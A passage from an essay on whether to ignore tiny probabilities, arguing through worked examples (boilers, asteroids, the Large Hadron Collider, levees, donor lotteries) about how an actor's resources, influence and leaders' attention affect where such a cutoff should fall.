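Delegation can save a lot of work. If a million households each spent an hour finding out whether old boilers are dangerous, and valued that hour at $50, the total cost would be $50 million. One agency could study the question for $1 million, far more than any single household could justify spending, and publish its advice.

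Unlike Adler's adviser, a real agency has limited reasoning power, so it also has to decide which dangers to study and when to stop. It faces the same regress as the households, with a larger budget. The households also have to decide whether to trust the agency. They can look at how well it has dealt with common dangers, but this may be weak evidence of how well it judges very rare ones.

When nobody has enough information to set a rule or advise others, Sunstein suggests taking small, reversible steps, like a couple who live together before deciding whether to marry. A regulator could allow a new chemical in one town before approving it for the whole country. This works for problems that show up quickly and that people can fix. If the chemical kills one person in a million, a trial in a town of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of causing a death, so it would almost certainly fail to reveal the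 risk.

### Checking a cutoff against its record

An agent can learn from experience whether a rule works for common risks. A delivery company that ignores minor faults in its vans will soon find out if breakdowns cost more than the inspections it skipped. Thorstad notes that heuristics often perform well in the environments they are adapted to, and the company can adapt its rule as the results come in.

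An agent can learn very little from experience about events that have never happened. Suppose an agency has ignored a possible disaster for 100 years because it put the annual probability at one in a million, and the disaster hasn't happened. The table shows how likely 100 years without the disaster would be if the true annual probability were higher, assuming it stays constant.

| True annual probability | Chance of no disaster in 100 years |
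|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |

The agency would probably have seen no disaster even if it had underestimated the risk a thousandfold. Someone who initially considered annual risks of one in a million and one in 1,000 equally likely should now be about 52.5% confident in one in a million. The agency would need about 3 million years without a disaster to rule out an annual probability above one in a million with 95% confidence.

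A bad rule can also have an excellent record. Suppose an agency saves $1 million a year by skipping precautions against a disaster that would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. If the precautions would prevent the disaster, the agency is losing $10 million a year in expectation to save $1 million. But there is a 95% chance that it will get through 50 years without the disaster, with $50 million saved and no losses on its books.

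The record is even harder to interpret for a disaster that would kill everyone. Nobody would be left to look back on one, so anyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened.

A record can also fail to reveal harm that is already happening. Lundgren and Stefánsson report an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which different substances each raise people's risk of death by half a percentage point. One raises the risk from almost zero to 0.5%, killing about five in every 1,000 people exposed to it, and investigators can identify them as its victims. Another raises the risk from 10% to 10.5% and kills about as many, but investigators can't distinguish those deaths from ordinary variation in the hundred or so that would have happened anyway.

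An agency can learn more from its record by looking at many hazards together. Suppose it has ignored 10,000 unrelated hazards because it estimated each one's annual probability at less than one in 10,000. If its estimates are right, fewer than one should occur per year on average. If five occur in the first year, its estimates are almost certainly too low, and the agency learns this long before it could test any single estimate. But a good result would show only that the estimates are about right on average. It would provide little evidence about a danger unlike the others on the list, such as a new technology. For that danger, the agency would have to rely on the analysis that produced the estimate.

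## Does more analysis make a tiny probability reliable enough to act on?

An agency with no record to check a probability against can still pay for more analysis, but how much this helps depends on why the estimate is unreliable. If the staff left things out because they ran out of time, more staff can add them. If they have already considered all the evidence and it doesn't settle the question, spending more time on it won't help.

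Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger in the street who reaches into a bag and pulls out a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on the bags of such strangers, and a faster computer wouldn't supply any. Many philosophers conclude that you should have an imprecise credence, which is a range such as 10% to 80% instead of a single number. Elga rejects their conclusion, but his example shows that evidence can be too thin for any amount of thinking to settle a question. Money would help only if it bought new evidence, such as a look inside the bag.

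### Amorphous credences

Monton calls credences in very remote possibilities "amorphous". In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, he writes that "we aren't cognitively capable of making well-thought-out precise probability assignments" to so many possibilities, and that it is best to treat them all as having zero probability.

Suppose a mugger offers you $1 billion tomorrow for the $1 in your wallet, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will pay. But if you refuse, a second mugger might turn up and give you $2 billion. If the chance of that is above one in 2 billion, you should keep your dollar. To maximise expected value, you therefore have to compare two tiny probabilities that you can barely estimate, and you could easily think of more possibilities to include.

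Monton describes this as a limit of the mind. If he is right, an institution with more staff could make its credences less amorphous, and an ideal agent would not have the problem. But the evidence in the example also seems limited, because no team of analysts could find out how often a more generous mugger follows the first. He also thinks people should avoid life-changing decisions that a tiny adjustment to their probabilities would reverse, and this reason for ignoring such possibilities applies to institutions too.

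### Known chances and uncertain models

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote the defence of rounding down for Rethink Priorities, puts more weight on the evidence. She first distinguishes known chances from uncertainty about how the world works. On a fair American roulette wheel, the chance of red is 18 in 38, or about 47%. In an unfamiliar casino, you might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that someone has rigged it to land on black every time. Your credence in red is then about 24%, but neither wheel has a 24% chance of landing on red. The 24% combines the chance of red on each wheel with your uncertainty about which one you are playing.

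*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly uses "risk" for probabilities from a well-understood model, where you can be confident about what would happen over many trials, and "uncertainty" for gaps in the model itself.

A tiny probability can be reliable if it is a known chance. For example, a ticket in a fair lottery with 100 million tickets has a one-in-100-million chance of winning. Clatterbuck leaves open whether it is reasonable to round such chances down to zero. She defends rounding down only for credences that reflect uncertainty about which model is true. She thinks Pascal's mugging and nearly every real long shot involve credences of this kind.

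Clatterbuck's reason is that evidence has limited resolution. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you may be able to tell that a board is between 10.25 and 10.75 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck thinks you may treat probabilities as equal when your evidence is too imprecise to distinguish them, so you may treat 50.001% as 50% and 0.001% as zero.

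This lets her answer the complaint that any cutoff is arbitrary, because the evidence determines how low a probability can go before it becomes indistinguishable from zero. She admits that some arbitrariness remains, because if you are 75% confident that a probability is high enough to change your decision, you still have to judge whether that is too uncertain to act on.

But evidence too weak to distinguish a probability from zero may also be too weak to rule out a larger one. Suppose your evidence is consistent with any probability of a disaster from zero to one in 900 million, and the disaster would kill a trillion future people. The expected loss is then between zero and about 1,100 lives, and the evidence doesn't support the low end of that range more than the high end.

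This is why Clatterbuck argues that rounding down is permissible but doesn't claim that it is always required. She draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks someone with an imprecise credence (a range of probabilities) may act on any probability in the range, and may choose which one for practical or moral reasons. Similarly, a physicist can ignore friction in one calculation and include it when designing a car. Clatterbuck points out that this may permit too much. If you always give some credence to a model on which the event is impossible, zero is always in the range, and you may always round down.

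### One neglected danger, or several

Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is hardest to defend when only one improbable outcome matters and wrongly ignoring it would be worse than wrongly acting on it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and you can buy a missile whose chance of stopping it is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. If the missile costs $1 million and stopping the asteroid is worth $80 quadrillion ($10 million for each of 8 billion lives), buying it has a positive expected value when its chance of success is above one in 80 billion, which is the cost divided by the value.

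You can't tell from your evidence whether the real chance is above or below this. If you overestimate it, you waste $1 million, but if you underestimate it, you may give up a chance to save everyone. Clatterbuck thinks you should act on one of the higher probabilities in the range, even if you would normally ignore anything below one in 100 million.

Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is more reasonable when the missile might also do harm. Suppose it has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the Earth from an asteroid that might hit, and a one-in-5-billion chance of falling into the hands of terrorists who use it to cause a collision. On these figures, the missile is five times as likely to save the world as to destroy it. If the risk of theft is actually ten times higher, the missile is twice as likely to destroy the world as to save it. No one has evidence good enough to tell these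 cases apart, and a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic.

She warns donors about the same mistake. Someone might count the small chance that a new technology prevents an AI catastrophe but leave out the chance that it makes one happen sooner. Further analysis can usefully reveal ways for a project to backfire, but each one adds another probability that is hard to estimate. It is also hard to be sure that a danger is the only one, because there may be others that nobody has thought of.

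Sometimes a decision can't wait for better evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on and that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. Monton makes a similar allowance for a donor who has to spend a large sum quickly or lose it.

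### Elga's case for precise credences

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has an imprecise credence. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
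| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 |

Anyone with a single credence will take at least one of these bets, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and B if it is above 40%. With your range, each bet looks good at some probabilities and bad at others, so it seems reasonable to turn down either one. But if you turn down both, you give up a guaranteed $5.

You could avoid this by always betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you, and it is odd for evidence too vague to support an exact credence to support an exact price. He also considers a rule that anyone who turns down Bet A must take Bet B. But someone who has just turned down Bet A stands to win or lose the same amounts as someone who only ever sees Bet B, so Elga thinks rationality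 can't require different choices from them.

The same kind of trap works with tiny probabilities. Suppose your credence in some remote event ranges from zero to one in 900 million. One bet pays you $3 billion if the event happens and costs you $1 if it doesn't. Another costs you $2 billion if it happens and pays you $2 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees you at least $1. Someone who consistently rounds the event down to zero bets as if they had a precise credence of zero, so they turn down the first bet, take the second, and avoid the mistake of rejecting both. But Elga's objection to the midpoint rule then applies to rounding down too, because vague evidence doesn't support betting as if the probability were exactly zero, just as it doesn't support an exact price of $45.

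Elga's view is partly compatible with Clatterbuck's. He allows that the same evidence may make several precise credences reasonable, so two officials could assign different probabilities to the same danger. His argument counts mainly against Moss's idea that one person may switch between probabilities from one decision to the next, because someone who did so between the two bets could miss out on the sure gain.

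The argument also concerns only ideal agents, and Elga notes that two of the theories he criticises could still be sound advice for people who aren't perfectly rational. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that even if an agent with unlimited reasoning power needs precise credences, this doesn't tell us what ours should be. Others reject Elga's conclusion even for ideal agents. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the lack of an exact height at which a person becomes tall.

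Even if Elga is right, a precise credence isn't necessarily reliable. His ideal agent would have an exact credence about the stranger's bag after seeing three objects, but the fourth could change it a great deal.

### When the analysis is wrong

An analysis can also produce a precise figure that is badly wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a possible catastrophe gives only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

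P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical line means "if". Suppose the report gives a probability of one in a billion. You think the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

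A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical papers, which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the decay of one of the particles involved.

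If the report's figure is one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other probability would be higher. With a figure of 40%, the mistake could plausibly go either way. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had helped assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. At that level, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

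So the chance of error is a poor reason to round a calculated probability down to zero. Someone with a cutoff of one in 100 million would ignore the catastrophe if they accepted the report's figure, but would have to consider it once they allowed for flaws in the report. If they use a cutoff at all, they should apply it to the corrected probability.

The correction also has a weakness, because it depends on a guess about how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. The table varies that guess while holding the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

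| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what this number should be. The formula gives us a good reason to distrust the report's estimate of one in a billion, but not a comparable reason to trust a replacement such as one in a million. The corrected estimate is therefore also a credence with poor resolution, and Clatterbuck's question of how to act on such a credence still applies.

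Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. The collider was different because physicists had described specific ways it might destroy the Earth, such as by creating a black hole, and switching it off would have avoided those risks.

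### Mistakes in a guess

When people guess a tiny probability without a detailed analysis, they can guess too high or too low. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) imagines a friend warning Pascal that he may misjudge how honest a mugger is. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of mugger. One kind has a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being honest and the other a one-in-100-quintillion chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so whichever kind he guesses he has met, the chance that the mugger is honest is the average of the two, about one in 20 quadrillion.

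Pascal should therefore halve his estimate if a mugger seems relatively honest, and multiply it by about 5,000 if the mugger seems especially dishonest. Since muggers promise more to people who trust them less, he should sometimes refuse the honest-looking mugger and pay the suspicious-looking one. Allowing for his own mistakes changes which offers Pascal accepts, but he is still a fanatic.

Russell also gives a reason why guesses about tiny probabilities may tend to be too high. Suppose you are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true chance is 1 in a million, guesses of 10, 1 and 0.1 in a million average 3.7 in a million. A donor who uses such guesses to compare speculative projects will overestimate many of them and should often scale the guesses down. But scaling a guess down by any factor still leaves it above zero.

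### Analysis that adds evidence

More analysis can make a calculated probability much more reliable if it provides a separate argument for the same conclusion. Suppose another team finds a different way to show that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, and its argument also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, the total probability falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

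The improvement is much smaller if both teams rely on the same assumption. If the new argument is also flawed in one out of ten cases where the old one is, the total falls only to about one in 10 million. Paying for a second opinion from people with the same training and model may therefore achieve less than the budget suggests.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous one was wrong. As Ord and colleagues explain, physicists first argued that any black hole the collider produced would decay rapidly. If it didn't, it would be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If it did lose its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or it would be a kind of black hole that cosmic rays would also have produced in dense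 stars. Black holes of that kind would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

An argument with more steps can be less reliable if every step has to be right. An earlier report put the risk that a different collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one, far larger than the risk the report estimated. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

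Extra computing can provide new evidence when researchers can run the system they are studying. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output by concentrating samples on the region where that output occurs. Methods of this kind often break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six steps, the event has a probability of one in a million, and researchers might need thousands of samples to estimate it instead of millions.

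Such an estimate can still be wrong if the system later faces situations that the researchers didn't sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts of the worst failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The standard forecast was too low when a rare, high-risk kind of task was usually missing from the data behind it but present when the agents were in use. The researchers designed the test to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. It does show that a large sample can be falsely reassuring, because taking more samples of other kinds of tasks won't reveal the risk from a kind that nobody included.

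### How well do people and AI systems forecast rare events?

For dangers that nobody can simulate, an institution may have to rely on expert judgement. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on many ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots in a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, against people with exceptional forecasting records.

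Neither result shows that people or AI systems can tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event. Metaculus says typical questions in the spring 2026 tournament included how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots and professionals had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus reports no separate results for very small probabilities.

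A tournament of this size couldn't test forecasts of tiny probabilities anyway, for the same reason that a century without a disaster reveals little about the disaster's annual probability. If all 99 questions had been about unrelated one-in-1,000 events, probably none of the events would have happened, and a forecaster who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would then have scored slightly better than one who gave the correct figure. Forecasters who are accurate about ordinary events may well be better than others at judging remote ones, but their scores can't show how far to trust their one-in-a-million estimates.

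## Should actors with more resources round down less?

A government can pay for analysis that no household could afford. If people may ignore tiny probabilities because thinking about them takes too much time and money, a government seems to have less of an excuse. The argument goes like this:

1. Only the decision costs it saves can justify a cutoff, and these savings must outweigh the mistakes it causes.
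2. The less it costs to analyse an outcome, compared with the harm the analysis could prevent, the lower the cutoff should be.
3. Analysis usually costs larger actors less, compared with the harm it could help them prevent.
4. So larger actors should usually have lower cutoffs.

The argument extends Adler's claim about decision costs to reach a conclusion he doesn't draw. He writes about government agencies and doesn't compare their officials with private individuals. The other philosophers and economists discussed so far don't draw this conclusion either.

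Anyone who agrees with Monton that even ideal agents may round down will deny that only decision costs can justify a cutoff. And if the evidence can't settle how likely an outcome is, a bigger research budget changes little. The argument therefore works best when paying for more research could greatly improve the estimate of an outcome's probability.

### What cutoff would an institution have?

The formula from the boiler example gives a rough idea of how much lower an institution's cutoff might be. The cutoff is c ÷ (q × f × L), where c is the cost of considering an outcome, L is the loss, and q × f is the share of the expected loss that considering it would avert. Suppose an institution is worried about a disaster that would kill a million people, and it values preventing each death at $10 million. L is then $10 trillion. If a study costs $10 million and q × f is 0.01, the cutoff is

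$10 million ÷ (0.01 × $10 trillion) = 1 in 10,000

With a $1 million study, the institution's cutoff is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the householder with the old boiler, so the institution should round down less. With the more expensive study, the institution's cutoff is only five times lower than the householder's, because its stakes are a million times higher but the study costs 200,000 times as much as the householder's hour.

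The table adds some other cases.

| Who is considering what | Cost | Lives at stake | Share averted (q × f) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder, old boiler | $50 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Institution, disaster | $1 million | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Institution with little influence, disaster | $1 million | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Householder, disaster | $50 | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 |
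| Night watchman at a dam, disaster | $50 | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Institution, one old boiler | $1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 | never worth it |

The night watchman has by far the lowest cutoff in the table, though he may be the poorest person in it, because an hour of his time costs little, a million people live downstream, and he can raise the alarm. If two institutions are equally rich, but one can do almost nothing about a disaster and the other can do a lot, the first should have a cutoff a thousand times higher.

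Wealth still matters, because money spent on one study is not available for another. Suppose an agency has $10 million and a list of 100 possible studies that cost $1 million each. If the best study it turns down would avert $5 million of expected losses, then spending $1 million on another study means giving up that $5 million benefit, which raises its cutoff for the disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. An agency with ten times the budget could pay for every study on the list and use the lower cutoff. In this example, being richer lowers the cutoff by a factor of five, whereas influence changed it by a factor of 1,000 in the table.

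In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an online discussion, one contributor similarly argues that someone deciding whether to work on preventing an AI catastrophe should focus on their chance of influencing the outcome rather than the chance of a catastrophe. A donor and a government could therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still be right to give it very different amounts of attention.

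### Specialists, shared studies and donor lotteries

Large organisations can analyse risks faster by employing specialists. A structural engineer may see in an hour whether a crack is dangerous, while the building's owner would need weeks of reading. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay defending work on unlikely disasters, points out that serious failures such as building collapses may happen about once per million structure-years, or less. This rate is low because many people take care over design, construction and maintenance. Each of them makes only a tiny difference, since one careless inspection rarely causes a disaster, but nobody thinks a thorough inspector is foolish.

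Suppose inspections reduce a building's annual chance of collapse from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and a collapse would kill 50 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the inspections prevent an expected loss of $4,500 a year per building (nine in a million × 50 × $10 million). An owner who ignores annual risks below one in 10,000 would skip them. If this happened across a million buildings, about nine more would collapse and 450 more people would die each year.

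A study also costs less per decision when it is reused. If an agency uses a $1 million study for 1,000 similar decisions, the cost is $1,000 per decision, and the cutoff for each is 1,000 times lower than if every decision needed a new study. But any mistake in the study affects all 1,000 decisions, whereas a thousand households making their own rough guesses would make more mistakes without all making the same one.

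Smaller actors can often use the same study, so publishing it can lower the cutoffs of people who could never have paid for it. *Asteroid Detection*, a report by the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, explains that most of the expected harm from asteroids comes from unlikely but extremely destructive impacts. Finding most of the largest asteroids therefore removes much of the estimated risk, and a NASA study indicated that astronomers had already found 93% of those more than a kilometre wide. Open Philanthropy didn't check these claims, although it thought the 93% figure was probably robust. It could have afforded its own review but had good reason to rely on NASA's work, and so does a householder, who can read the figure for free.

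Small donors can also gain some of the advantages of size by entering a donor lottery. Suppose 1,000 donors put $1,000 each into a pot and draw one of their names at random. The winner decides which charities receive the $1 million. Each donor has a one-in-1,000 chance of directing $1 million, so on average each still directs $1,000.

The lottery makes more research worth doing. Suppose 100 hours of research, worth $5,000, would allow a donor to do 10% more good with their money. Someone giving $1,000 alone would use $5,000 worth of time to gain the equivalent of $100. The winner of the lottery would gain the equivalent of $100,000 from the same research, and the other 999 donors wouldn't need to do any. Before the draw, each donor can expect to gain $95, a thousandth of the winner's net gain of $95,000.

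A donor might still worry that the winner will be lazy or will support something she thinks is worthless. Rounding down too readily would also keep her from joining. If she ignores chances below one in 100, she has to treat her own one-in-1,000 chance of winning as zero, so entering looks like giving $1,000 to whatever a stranger chooses. The lottery therefore helps small donors investigate improbable outcomes only if they take their small chance of winning seriously.

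### Cutoffs that fall with the scale of the matter

The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed that how small a probability must be to ignore it depends on scale. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the foundations of probability theory, he decided in 1939 that a probability is negligible at one in a million on the human scale, one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) on the terrestrial scale, and one in 10⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale.

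A lower cutoff makes sense for the whole Earth if the same risk could affect everyone. About 2 billion people were alive in 1939. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of suffering some misfortune, it would happen to about 2,000 of them. If each had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, the chance of it happening to anyone would be only about one in 500,000.

But Borel's scales are weak support for the argument from resources, because they depend on the size of the matter and not on who is deciding. A billionaire crossing the road still faces a risk on the human scale. Borel and several other French mathematicians also treated events of very small probability as impossible. This view is related to a principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an event of tiny probability, picked out in advance, will not happen. Some writers thought that only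 this principle could connect probability theory with observable facts. But the principle is about what we can predict, not how much money to spend on preventing an event.

Monton disagrees with Borel about scale. According to Rethink Priorities, he thinks people can reasonably have different cutoffs, but each person's cutoff should stay the same across contexts. If he is right, someone who starts making decisions for a whole country should keep the same cutoff even though the stakes are higher.

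A calculation by the astronomer Martin Rees supports paying more attention to tiny probabilities when deciding for the whole world. Boslough (2019) discusses Rees's remark to a newspaper that it would be worth spending $1 billion a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. The figure assumes that every few million years an impact kills a billion people, and it values each life at several million dollars. It also adds the cost of recovery, which it takes to be ten years of world output at about $100 trillion a year. With $3 million per life and an impact every 4 million years, the sum is

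($3 quadrillion + $1 quadrillion) ÷ 4 million years = $1 billion a year

An impact with an annual probability of one in 4 million can therefore justify a large public programme. The $1 billion comes to about 12 cents each when shared among 8 billion people. They could reasonably pay a few specialists to think about asteroids, although it would make no sense for everyone to spend even an hour a year doing so.

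Boslough calls the figure only a ballpark estimate. People disagree widely about the value of irreplaceable things such as lives, ecosystems and historic cities, and he thinks nobody can measure that value objectively. The figure is also the cost of the whole risk, so a programme that could remove only a tenth of the risk would be worth at most $100 million a year.

American regulators have generally not based their cutoffs on the total harm at stake. The one-in-a-million cancer cutoffs that Adler describes usually apply to the risk to one highly exposed person, so a chemical that reaches 100 million people has to pass the same test as one that reaches 100 people.

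For natural disasters, the cutoffs are much higher. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, and ignored larger floods. Levees around cities typically protect against about a 500-year flood. Building codes commonly aim to prevent collapse in earthquakes up to the size expected about once in 475 years. Over 70 years, a flood larger than the 1% level has about a 50% chance of happening, and an earthquake above the building standard has about a 14% chance.

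These figures aren't directly comparable with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, because a flood may kill nobody and a higher levee can be very expensive. But a flood could also devastate a whole town, so it is odd for engineers to ignore it at a probability hundreds of thousands of times higher than the cancer cutoff. These rules all come from the same wealthy government, so having more resources doesn't guarantee a low cutoff, or even a consistent one.

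### A billion missiles

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives an example in which cutoffs that look reasonable for each individual lead to disaster. As Rethink Priorities tells it, an asteroid is going to end all life on Earth. People could do a billion things to help, each of which would require a moderate sacrifice and reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, each person treats their own contribution as worthless, so nobody acts and everyone dies.

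Kosonen's version uses missiles. Each has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid, and one hit is enough to push it off course. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, firing a billion of them gives about a 63% chance of survival:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.63

A government that could buy all the missiles would see this 63% chance and act, even with the same cutoff of one in 100 million and no better analysts. Because it would make all the choices itself, it would combine a billion negligible chances into one large chance. This gives large actors a reason, unrelated to decision costs, to take action that small actors would rule out.

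Kosonen's solution for individuals is to assess everyone's choices together. If the total probability of the outcome is above the cutoff, nobody should ignore their own share of it. Each person then counts the one-in-a-billion chance in full. In the earlier missile example, where saving humanity is worth $80 quadrillion, buying a $1,000 missile has an expected benefit of $80 million.

Her proposal doesn't require people to pay Pascal's mugger. Even if an enormous number of people met the mugger and all of them paid, the chance that at least one would receive the reward would still be tiny, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Similarly, buying a billion missiles instead of one would barely improve the odds of a hit if they all relied on the same theory of guidance and it had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. A large budget can turn many small chances into a big one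 only if the attempts don't all depend on the same unlikely assumption.

Elections have a similar structure. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) replied to two essays claiming that utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances. He argued that utilitarians who did so would have no reason to vote or to contribute to many other public goods. He used an estimate that one vote had a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With about 230 million Americans at the time, a vote for the better candidate would have an expected total benefit of about 2.3 times what the average American would gain if that candidate won. A campaign that brings out a million extra voters might have roughly a one-in-100 chance of deciding the election, so it could still act under a cutoff that would lead each of its supporters to stay at home.

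Someone still has to decide which choices to group together. The billion missiles clearly belong together, but a donor to asteroid research could include only other gifts to the same project, or every attempt to prevent human extinction. The total probability of success rises as she includes more, and if the group is large enough, she may never be able to ignore a tiny probability. A government can add up the projects in its own budget, but it faces the same question of what to include when it acts alongside other governments.

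The asteroid case is less of a problem for a cutoff based on decision costs. The collision is certain if nobody acts, and only each person's influence on it is tiny. If an hour's thought costs $50 and gives you a 50% chance of buying a missile, its expected benefit is about $40 million, so the hour is worth spending. The disaster happens because people apply a fixed cutoff to their own influence without considering the stakes.

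### Attention at the top

An institution with more money can hire more analysts, but its minister or chief executive has no more time. Suppose an agency's leaders have 200 hours a year for decisions, and each decision takes an hour. If the agency hires ten times as many analysts, they may bring the leaders ten times as many problems, but the leaders can still decide only 200.

A leader who spends an hour on a new danger gives up the good that hour could have done elsewhere. If the least important of the 200 decisions still averts $5 million of expected losses, the hour costs $5 million, whatever the leader's salary. For the disaster that would kill a million people, with q × f at 0.01, the cutoff is then 1 in 20,000. If an analyst whose hour costs $100 could do as much good with it, the analyst's cutoff would be 1 in a billion.

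An agency usually can't round down less just by assigning tiny probabilities to analysts, because an analyst normally needs a leader's approval to act. An analyst can investigate a one-in-a-million danger with little effort, but if acting on it would take an hour of the leaders' time, the agency should still ignore it. Hiring more analysts could even raise the probability below which leaders ignore dangers, because the analysts may find better uses for the leaders' time.

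One solution is to let analysts make more of the decisions. An inspector who is allowed to close a dangerous bridge doesn't have to persuade anyone to spend an hour considering the danger. But leaders may be unable to tell whether the analysts are using their power well. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016) describes this problem between American agencies and the judges who review them. Much of what experts know is hard to explain to people outside their field, and explaining it takes time and distorts it. An organisation's board may have the same difficulty with its own engineers.

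Gersen and Vermeule think agencies fall far short of ideal rationality. Agencies have limited time, information and money, so they often have good reasons to choose a policy without comparing it with every alternative, or to choose one that isn't the best available. Some judges and legal scholars have wanted courts to take a "hard look" at whether an agency considered everything relevant. Gersen and Vermeule would require only that agencies act for reasons, which can include the limits of their own knowledge.

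One of their main examples is close to rounding down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided to assume, when issuing licences, that the permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant environmental impact. A lower court rejected this "zero-release" assumption as arbitrary, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1983. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

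The case was not unusual. According to Gersen and Vermeule, agencies lost only five of the 64 claims of arbitrary action that the Supreme Court decided between its 1982 term and their article. They caution that Supreme Court cases aren't typical, and that agencies do somewhat less well in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Gersen and Vermeule show that even a large institution can be far from the point where the time and effort of deciding stop mattering. But an agency's limited time doesn't show that it should ignore as much as a household does, because a commission with hundreds of specialists can think about nuclear waste far more carefully than a family living near a reactor. A court's deference also doesn't show that an agency decided well, and the ruling on nuclear waste isn't evidence that the waste was safe.

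An institution's size and public role can also make careful thought more expensive, because it may have to justify its decisions. If an agency must spend another $1 million defending each $1 million study in court, its cutoff doubles. A private donor can usually change her mind without writing a report.

### More dangers, real and invented

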